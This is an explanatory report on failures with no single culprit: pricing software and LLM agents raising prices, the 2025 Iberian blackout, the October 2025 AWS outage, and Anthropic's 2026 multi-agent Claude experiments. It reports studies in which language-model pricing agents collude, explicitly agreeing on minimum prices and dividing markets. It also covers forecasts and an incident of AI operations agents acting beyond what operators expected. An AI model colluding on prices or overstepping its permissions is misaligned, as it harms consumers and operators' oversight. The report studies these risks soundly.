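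This is close to an isolation test in the field, with software that firms were using. The programs did measurable harm when every station in a local market used one, but not when a single station did. Few drivers would have noticed the increase. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3% of the price.

Clark and Ershov also report that stations in fully automated markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishments in the simulations. Healthy competition could also produce quick matching, but the rise in margins makes punishment a more plausible explanation.

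Nobody outside the industry knows which stations used which program. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, notes that German stations widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. The case for harm without a culprit would be stronger if competitors ran different programs, because higher prices under a shared program might come from something in its design. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software to find out which programs competitors use.

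### Language models in the same market

The objection that pricing programs learn too slowly applies much less to language models, because their training already covers price wars. The evidence so far comes from simulations, not from shops that use these models.

Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents could communicate only through their prices. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and chose a price. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

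The researchers compared two sets of instructions. One ended with a directive that the agent not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that a lower price usually means more sales. In 21 runs of each, both sets produced prices above the competitive level. The first set led to higher prices, which sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge.

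In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.2, using only the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47. The average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, about half of what the slow learners had achieved. But the agents needed only hundreds of rounds, instead of hundreds of thousands.

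The agents' notes contain a partial explanation. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they used a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by almost the same amount.

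The notes do affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between competitive and monopoly prices. Retaliation was also weak. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, when one agent changed its price by 10 cents, the other changed its price by about 1 cent on average in the next round. When the researchers gave the two agents in a market different instructions, the one encouraged to undercut earned more than its rival. Some of the high prices may therefore be the result of poor play that a better competitor could exploit, which is similar to the older objection about failed learning.

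The result also depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price fell below the competitive level. Language models therefore do not always collude, and a shopkeeper has no easy way to know whether a harmless-looking sentence in the instructions will determine if they do.

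Programs can also collude over things other than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that decided how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight of the company's agents. They all bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit from selling them. In the first round, one agent wrote, "A price war just burns everyone's margin." When they had a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3, as people in an ordinary cartel would.

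Anthropic then removed the direct channels. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. This result is more relevant to harm without an agreement, but the evidence for collusion is weaker. Competing sellers of identical goods also match prices, at a low level, and Anthropic does not report how high the agents' matched prices were.

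In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines and can talk to one another. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 Andon Labs experiment in which language models used communication of this kind to collude. The researchers suggest that real markets could turn out worse than their own experiment, where prices were the only signal. That seems right, since companies are unlikely to cut their agents off from email.

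### RealPage and the missing agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the European Union's Article 101 forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks neither kind of rule in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. Courts have had good reasons to focus on agreements, since high prices can have innocent causes and judges cannot inspect the pricing strategy in a manager's head.

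The best-known legal fight over pricing software concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. By June 2023 it faced more than 20 lawsuits alleging that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher rents, a more conventional accusation than programs raising prices without an agreement. Lawyers call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke, because competitors coordinate through a shared partner instead of talking to each other. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

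The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would stop RealPage's software from using competing landlords' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and would allow it to train on such data only if the data was at least a year old.

Pricing software also has defenders. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes evidence that it makes rents respond faster to the market, so they can fall further in a downturn. The allegation against RealPage was about the shared data, which a regulator can restrict without banning software that sets prices. That remedy requires a hub through which competitors share data, and petrol stations that each buy a different program don't have one.

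Recent rules close some gaps but still don't cover pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and bans coercing others to follow its prices, so a case still requires either an agreement or coercion. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors hold firms responsible for what their pricing algorithms do, but the conduct itself must still be illegal. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, similarly said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

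Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with human managers. A program that answers every price cut with a lasting price war would look suspicious. This test should work reasonably well for a fixed program, but less well for a language model, because changing one sentence of its instructions can change its behaviour.

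Garra tried remedies that do not depend on reading the program. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Adding a new competitor worked best. A rule that charged the agents expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level even under the instructions that had raised prices most. However, courts could not apply that rule to tacit collusion unless lawmakers first allowed damages claims for high prices set without an agreement.

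## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, when their electricity grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. Power was fully restored in Portugal just after midnight and in Spain at 4:00 a.m., according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

The blackout was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, which published its conclusions in March 2026. Most of the times and megawatt figures below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on those conclusions.

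### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Too high a voltage damages equipment, so power plants have protection relays, devices that measure the voltage and automatically disconnect the plant when the voltage rises above a set level.

The voltage depends largely on reactive power. The current in a European grid alternates through 50 cycles a second, and in each cycle motors, coils and power lines store some energy and then return it. Reactive power is this back-and-forth flow of energy, which does no useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr), and measure the power that runs lamps and factories in megawatts (MW). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage.

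A long transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces a fairly steady amount whenever it is on, and absorbs more as it carries more current. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it absorbs, which raises the voltage.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had two main ways to hold the voltage down. One was shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which staff switched on and off by hand. The other was conventional power plants, such as gas and nuclear, which had to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage.

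Spain's rules required wind and solar plants only to run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for every megawatt it generates. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorb about 100 MVAr less, and the voltage rises.

### The oscillations before the collapse

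For almost five minutes from 12:03, power flows and voltages in Spain swung back and forth about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes the swings to a probable fault in the controls of a solar plant in Badajoz province. A slower oscillation, of a kind that sometimes runs across the whole European grid, followed at 12:19.

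Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart responded with measures they had agreed in advance. They switched on additional lines, reduced Spain's exports to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), 11 of the additional lines were in Spain.

The measures stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because the grid now had more lines with less current in each. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the swings were pulling the voltage down. They began to reconnect them at 12:22, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was on. Red Eléctrica had asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but it could not be ready before 14:00.

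The voltage stayed within Spain's limits throughout. The operators had followed the procedure and solved the immediate problem, but their actions left less margin for handling the next one.

### The last 90 seconds

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025, later updated) takes several figures for the final minute from the panel's full report. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants at fixed power factor reduced their output by about 500 MW, partly as a routine response to new schedules. Smaller wind and solar installations lost another 208 MW, and Enlit World noted that investigators had not established why when they published their first report. Near Granada, the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute.

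At 12:32:57 a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that linked wind and solar plants to the grid. The plants had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr.

No other large disconnection occurred for 19 seconds. Then, at 12:33:16, solar plants supplying 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz. Over the next two seconds the grid lost another 928 MW of wind and solar power in the provinces of Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres.

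These three events removed about 2,000 MW in 21 seconds. That was about 6% of the two countries' demand, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW for Spain and 5,900 MW for Portugal. The disconnections continued, and at 12:33:19 the peninsula's generators began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Red Eléctrica dates the collapse of the Spanish grid to 12:33:24.

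### How self-protection spread the failure

Each relay protected its own plant by disconnecting it, but together the relays amplified the voltage rise. Each disconnected plant had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and brought their relays closer to their limits. According to Red Eléctrica, after the Granada plants disconnected, the voltage at their substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV.

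Albustami and Taha measure the danger that one plant poses to another with a ratio:

K = (voltage rise that the first plant's disconnection causes at the second plant's relay) ÷ (how far that relay is below its limit)

If K reaches 1 and the voltage stays high long enough, the second plant disconnects too. K resembles gain, but it depends heavily on how high the voltage already is. In an invented example, losing one plant raises the voltage at its neighbours by 2 kV. A neighbour with 10 kV to spare has a K of 0.2 and stays connected. If the voltage had already drifted up by 8.5 kV, the same neighbour would have only 1.5 kV to spare, so K would be 1.33 and it would disconnect. A third plant with 3.5 kV to spare would survive either loss alone, but the two together raise its voltage by 4 kV, so it disconnects as well.

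To find out what was necessary for the collapse, Albustami and Taha simulated it on a model grid with 26 renewable plants, adjusted to resemble southern Spain that day. When the plants reduced their output, one disconnected after 15 seconds and 14 more followed within two seconds. The area broke away from the rest of the grid about four seconds after the first disconnection.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none disconnected. In another run, they assumed, artificially, that the grid kept the reactive absorption of every plant it lost. The cascade then stopped after five plants, but a growing oscillation still caused the area to break away 40 seconds after the first disconnection.

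This second run is good evidence that lost absorption, more than lost generation, drove the fast collapse. However, the model was tuned to produce a similar blackout. Its voltage also rose more slowly than Spain's did, and its plants disconnected faster.

### Why load shedding failed

When plants generate less than customers use, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below 50 cycles a second. The standard defence is load shedding, in which relays disconnect customers in steps until demand matches the remaining supply.

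Spain's automatic systems began cutting demand when the grid frequency fell to 49.5 cycles a second. They first disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, then factories, and then ordinary customers. But the frequency was falling because high voltage was causing power plants to disconnect, and cutting demand did nothing to lower the voltage.

Load shedding can raise the voltage. With fewer customers connected, the lines carry less current and absorb less reactive power, and the disconnected motors stop absorbing any. Red Eléctrica reported that load shedding spread the voltage problem into the northern half of Spain.

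The panel was more cautious. ENTSO-E's briefing states only that load shedding was "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature". According to Albustami and Taha's summary of the full report, the panel found that the shedding worked correctly on the transmission grid and that overvoltages were widespread before and during it. These findings do not establish that the shedding made the outcome worse.

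In the simulation, load shedding pushed the voltage at the plants to 31% above normal, and the last ten renewable plants disconnected. The harmful effect is therefore plausible, but the simulated area was by then already cut off and short of power, as Spain soon was, so it might well have failed anyway. The panel recommended that grid operators redesign their defence plans to handle fast voltage changes.

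The direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France while Spain ran out of power, because operators had set it to a constant flow to calm the oscillations.

### The panel's findings

The panel found no single root cause. It described a combination of factors, several of which were rules or settings that had seemed tolerable for years.

One factor was Spain's unusually wide voltage range. The upper limit for the 400 kV grid was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish plants could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, as Meyer-Tien notes, so a grid at its permitted maximum could have almost no margin left. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the last readings at one Badajoz substation before its plants disconnected were between 429.9 and 434 kV, which was within Spain's limit but above Portugal's.

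Many plants also had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The Granada plants disconnected when the grid was at 417.9 kV, although Spanish rules required plants to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour. The relay worked as set, but it measured the voltage on the plants' side of the transformer. The transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage there higher relative to normal, so the relay reached its limit of 10% above normal when the grid was only about 4.5% above. It then disconnected the plants without delay.

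The conventional plants contributed little to voltage control. Just before the voltage rose, those in the south were absorbing only 74 MVAr, while the plants at fixed power factor were absorbing 2,300 MVAr. The rule for conventional plants, which dated from 2000, was lenient. A plant passed if it met its target in at least nine of the 12 samples taken each hour. The rule set no response time, and there was no penalty for failing. Some plants failed to meet even this standard, but the panel did not determine whether they had broken the rule, since exemptions might have applied.

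By the last 38 seconds, staff could no longer switch reactors quickly enough to limit the voltage rise. The panel concluded that only automatic voltage control could have done so.

The blackout also fed a political argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that both ENTSO-E and Red Eléctrica rejected low inertia as a root cause. Inertia is the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, and critics of wind and solar power often point to it. How the renewable plants were controlled mattered much more, and in the simulation the same plants prevented the cascade once they responded to voltage.

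### The dispute over blame in Spain

The panel's brief excluded legal responsibility, so "no single cause" is a technical conclusion and does not clear anyone. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that experts from unaffected countries led the panel, but that its members included staff from Red Eléctrica and from the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator.

In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica blamed the generators, accusing conventional plants of failing to control the voltage as required and calling several disconnections "inappropriate". Grid operators normally plan for the grid to survive the loss of any one component, but Red Eléctrica counted a dozen failures in succession.

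The weak point in this defence is that Red Eléctrica had planned the day "always assuming that all groups comply", according to its own press release (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The evening before the blackout, a plant in Andalusia that should have run all day became unavailable. Another plant replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica decided it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Spain's large generators have in turn blamed the operator's planning.

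The CNMC considers Red Eléctrica responsible but has also opened cases against the utilities Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The only three cases that allege very serious violations concern Iberdrola, a company called ANAT, and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent. In May 2026 the regulator extended its proceedings to renewable energy companies.

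The possible fines came to €558 million in June, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). The first fines the regulator has proposed are for minor violations, with a ceiling of €600,000, as Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December. The regulator expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

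### Was there a single culprit?

The blackout passes the isolation test. When a plant disconnects on an ordinary day, the grid loses a few hundred megawatts and other plants make up the difference. On the morning of the blackout, rising voltage had already disconnected two railway transformers in Zaragoza province, with no serious consequences.

The replacement test is less clear-cut. By 12:32 the grid seems to have been so strained that many different events could have started the cascade. In Albustami and Taha's model of that state, 33 of the 74 events tested caused at least one more plant to disconnect. The loss of a single renewable plant had this effect for 20 of the 26 renewable plants.

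The Granada disconnection may have mattered more than this suggests, though. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage at one of the Badajoz substations barely changed in the 19 seconds after the disconnection. Without the voltage rise that the disconnection caused, the Badajoz plants might have stayed connected longer, and staff might have had time to switch on more reactors. But the Granada relay could cause so much damage only because other plants were close to disconnecting and nothing was automatically lowering the voltage.

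Some plants had settings that broke the requirements, and their owners can fairly be held responsible for that. They are more at fault than the arbitrageurs in the Flash Crash, who prudently stopped trading. But no single plant explains why the whole peninsula lost power. The people who wrote the voltage rules and planned the day's generation had far more influence over that than any one plant owner.

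## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs that tried to reach one of Amazon's databases in northern Virginia could no longer find it. The database, DynamoDB, belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies and runs many of its own services on DynamoDB. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Signal stopped working, British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's portal, and one brand of internet-connected mattress became almost useless, according to Gergely Orosz, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

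The database was still running, but its address had disappeared from the Domain Name System (DNS). In *What is DNS?*, Jacobson (2025) calls DNS the internet's phone book because it translates the names of websites and services into the numbers that computers use to connect.

Amazon restored the address in less than three hours, but most of the outage came afterwards because other systems could not recover on their own. The chronology comes mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. All times are Pacific, three hours behind Virginia.

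### How the address disappeared

DynamoDB's traffic in Virginia passes through hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread requests across servers. A planning program regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers to use and each one's share of the traffic. Three copies of an updating program then write the latest plan into DNS. Amazon runs the copies in separate zones so that the others can carry on if one fails.

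Before starting, each updater checks that its plan is newer than the one in use. It then updates several addresses for the database in turn, locking each one to keep other updaters out while it makes the change. If an address is already locked, the updater waits and tries again.

That night, one updater failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, called this very unusual in a conference talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Meanwhile, another updater applied a much newer plan to every address and began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans far older than the one it has just applied.

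At that moment, the late updater got the lock and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that result was now out of date. The other updater's clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age. Since that plan was now in use, the deletion left the database's main address blank.

The next update should have corrected this, but an update could not succeed unless it also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that staff could go back to it. With the active plan gone, there was nothing to point to, so none of the three updaters could write a new plan. Staff had to repair the address by hand, and many of their tools did not work because they relied on the updaters. They restored the address at 2:25 a.m.

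Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, reproduced the fault in a formal model, a simplified description of a system that software can check by stepping through possible sequences of events. The fault appeared only when the model split each updater's work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, rather than treating it as a single uninterrupted step. According to Demirbas, Amazon's updaters work in separate steps so that they do not have to wait for one another's slow tasks.

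### Why the servers could not recover

Amazon rents out virtual servers through its EC2 service. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine to track the machine's state, and renews the lease with a check every few minutes. These checks needed the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

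When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager began to set up new leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager then queued more attempts. The original problem was gone, but the manager was making no progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100,000 leases have expired and the manager can complete 200 renewals a second, so the whole job would take 500 seconds. The manager makes equal progress on all of them at once and abandons any attempt that takes longer than 300 seconds. After 300 seconds, every renewal is 60% complete and none has finished. All 100,000 start again, and the same thing happens 300 seconds later. Each failed attempt creates exactly one new attempt, so the gain is 1 and the queue never clears.

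The same manager could clear the queue if it processed fewer renewals at a time. A batch of 50,000 takes 250 seconds, which is within the limit, so two batches would clear the whole queue in 500 seconds. The manager would also have recovered without help if the original database failure had ended when only 50,000 leases had expired.

Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several measures. From 4:14 a.m. they throttled incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

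### Metastable failure

Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this kind of collapse a "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) summarized and extended the idea in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A system is vulnerable when it can handle its normal load, but a temporary overload could start a feedback loop. The loop can keep the system overloaded after whatever triggered the overload has gone, so that the system does very little useful work.

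Companies deliberately run vulnerable systems because those systems are efficient. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of ready answers that handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries (repeated attempts at a failed request) sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers recovered from over 55% by directly reducing the load. These figures are rough because many reports lacked detail and companies mostly publish reports on severe outages.

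Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote both papers, said three days after the Amazon outage that it might well have been partly metastable (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*). He compared such systems to an upright cereal box, which is much easier to knock over than to stand up again. The lease manager's collapse fits the definition closely. The blank address persisted only because the updaters were stuck, with no growing load to sustain it, so it does not fit.

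Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, praised the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its own novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that defining metastable failures as overload describes the symptom, not the cause. They call the underlying faults "sins of composition", in which each part's attempts to stabilise itself destabilise another. They prove that, under their assumptions, every metastable failure requires a cycle of parts that can disturb one another in this way. A cycle alone is not enough, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the system does its work.

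They demonstrate this with a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client that gets no answer sends its request again every four steps. The server catches up after a small surge, but after a large one it spends so much time answering repeats of requests it has already served that new requests time out, which produces more repeats. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that giving original requests priority over repeats can prevent the collapse without turning any customers away.

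The order of work also matters in the lease example. With the same number of machines, speed and time limit, a manager that finished renewals one at a time would complete 60,000 before the limit and the other 40,000 on the next attempt, provided that keeping the finished leases up to date took little effort. Amazon did not describe in its account how the real manager divided its time, so this remedy might not have worked there.

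### Automatic repairs that made things worse

Once EC2 could start virtual servers again, another system had to connect them to the network. That system had a large backlog, and from 6:21 a.m. new servers started long before their network connections were ready.

Amazon's load balancing service regularly tests its machines and the servers behind them, and takes any that fail out of DNS. It began testing new servers that did not yet have a working connection. Some tests failed even though the machines were healthy, then succeeded the next time, so the service kept removing machines and adding them back.

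This flickering put more load on the testing system, slowing it down and delaying further tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that moves traffic away from a zone that seems to have failed. The failover took working capacity out of service, and customers saw connection errors where the remaining machines could not carry the load. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 recovered.

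Failover clearly amplified the problem, but it is uncertain whether this was another metastable failure. The network delays causing the flickering lasted until 10:36, an hour after engineers switched failover off, so the timeline doesn't show whether the flickering would have continued without the delays.

Other automatic repairs failed because they needed resources that the outage had made scarce. In Redshift, a data analysis service, some machines' login credentials expired, and automation tried to replace the machines with new ones that EC2 could not start. Some customers' Redshift systems stayed unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. Replacing a machine or moving traffic away from it makes sense when one machine is broken and spares are available. Like load shedding in the Iberian blackout, these repairs were suited to a different kind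 of failure.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, had predicted this pattern in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017). He proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents involve either a manual attempt to fix something minor or unexpected behaviour from a part meant to improve reliability. In *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), he counted five such parts in the loss of the address alone: the spare updaters, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the pointer to the previous plan.

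The conjecture fits this outage well, but it comes from reading about large failures. Few public reports describe a spare updater taking over smoothly or a repair working, so the pattern does not mean that such safeguards do more harm than good.

### Was the race condition the culprit?

AWS says the root cause of the lost address was a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which separate processes happen to act. One company wrote, ran and corrected the code, so this case seems to have a culprit. In *It wasn't DNS after all*, Yan Cui, a cloud software specialist, also blames the race condition, but adds that one could ask "why?" again and blame whatever delayed the updater.

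The updaters pass the isolation test, because an updater running alone could not be overtaken and so would not write an old plan over a newer one. Each updater had also passed its own check that night. Howard said that engineers could run an ordinary test a million times without seeing the sequence that caused the outage. When Amazon built a formal model afterward, it found that the original design was correct but the code had since diverged from it, so checking the design at the start would not have prevented the outage.

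This defence is only partly convincing. All three updaters ran code from the same company, and that code no longer matched its own design. Demirbas calls the underlying mistake, acting on an out-of-date check, "classic". Amazon had a tested fix by 22 October and installed it worldwide by 28 October. The blank address therefore had an identifiable source, as Knight Capital's losses did, although engineers could find it only by studying several processes together.

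The replacement test gives a different result for the hours after 2:25 a.m. Anything that cut off the database for long enough would have let the leases expire, and the manager would probably have collapsed in the same way. Huang and colleagues argue that the root cause of a metastable failure "is not a specific hardware failure or a software bug", even though around 45% of the triggers in their survey were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs. Correcting the race condition did not help the lease manager recover from an overload. Amazon planned separate changes for that, including limits on incoming work and a new test of the manager's recovery.

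Amazon owned the updaters, the lease manager and the failover system, so it was responsible for the outage whichever of them contributed most to it. In the Flash Crash and the Iberian blackout, many companies with different interests shared responsibility.

Single ownership also made the response easier. By 5:38 a.m. Amazon had switched off the updaters worldwide, before its staff knew exactly how the race condition worked. This was fairly safe because existing addresses keep working if nobody changes them. Nobody had that much control in the other two cases. The Chicago exchange could pause trading in futures but not in shares, and Red Eléctrica depended on power plants that it did not own.

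Amazon published its account within three days, as Orosz notes, while American regulators took almost five months to report on the Flash Crash and the European panel took nearly 11 months to publish its final conclusions. But the most detailed evidence comes from the company at fault. Single ownership can also spread a fault more widely. Amazon used the same updating system in every region, and Howard said that the race condition could have occurred in any of them.

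### AI agents in charge of operations

The automation in this outage followed fixed rules, but several companies, including Microsoft and Datadog, now sell AI agents for running computer systems, as Hochstein describes in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*. The software engineer Boris Tane wants such agents to respond first when something breaks, fix what they can, and call a human only for problems that are new to them. He has founded a company based on this idea.

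Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that the agents will often succeed. But to fix anything, they need permission to change live systems without human approval. Hochstein expects that one day they will face a problem they cannot solve and make it worse by trying to fix it instead of calling for help. Staff would arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done about it. They might also have to counteract agents that were still attempting repairs.

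Better models might not remove this danger. A more capable agent can handle more situations, but Hochstein thinks its behaviour will also become harder to predict, and cites the OpenAI agents that intruded on Hugging Face in 2026. That incident shows that agents can pursue a task in ways their operators did not expect, but not how often an agent in charge of repairs would do so. Hochstein's scenario is a forecast.

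Amazon's use of AI after the outage offers limited evidence. Engineers asked Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to search megabytes of logs for the events that led to the failure. According to Kazuya's transcript, it picked out a failure at 11:49:33 p.m. The address had already disappeared at 11:48, so this failure was an effect of the fault and not its cause. The result still helped the engineers, who knew when the outage had begun and could search the minutes around it, but an agent with permission to act might have started repairing the wrong thing.

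At 9:36 that morning, engineers stopped the damage from automatic failover by switching off one function whose effects they understood. If an AI agent had caused the damage, they could have withdrawn its permissions just as quickly, but they would still have had to find out what it had changed.

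## Experiments with groups of Claude agents, 2026

Unlike the programs behind the Flash Crash and the Iberian blackout, which could only follow their rules, a language-model agent works out its own approach to a task. Groups of these agents can therefore go wrong in ways that nobody programmed. In a laboratory study in August 2026, Anthropic tested how groups of its own Claude models behave. The same study included the pricing game in which agents matched one another's prices to the penny.

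The models came from the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos lines, of which Mythos is the most capable. Within a line, a higher number means a newer model, and Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5.

### Working on a shared project

The groups did well when the work divided easily into separate parts. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces). Agents that worked independently, each on its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

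This comparison overstates how well the group did, because about half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar. Still, the two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the group did find some that the independent agents missed.

An agent that overlooked a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. Writing one program together is harder, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The games were bad with every model, and it made little difference whether the instructions named the teams to form or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

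With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents in the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups avoided most conflicts by not editing one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 group both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

### Copies that make the same choice

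In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch, a separate working version of the code, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

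Two stories with the same title do no harm. Sameness becomes dangerous when the shared choice is a mistake, because it produces a correlated failure. Suppose that 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making an error. If they err independently, the chance that exactly 50 of them fail together is

(number of ways to choose 50 agents from 100) × 0.01⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷²

Adding the chances of 51 or more failures barely changes this figure, so in practice that many agents never fail at once. But if the agents are identical and face the same situation, all 100 fail together 1% of the time.

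The average number of errors is one in both cases. A company that tests agents one at a time and finds a 1% error rate therefore can't tell whether it has 100 small risks or one big one.

Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical, but partly similar agents can fail together nearly as often as identical ones. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of following a shared habit, about the share that picked the same branch name. The habit is wrong 1% of the time, and agents that don't follow it choose independently, with the same error rate. Whenever the habit is wrong, about 60 agents fail. At least half the group therefore fails together almost 1% of the time, compared with 1% for identical agents.

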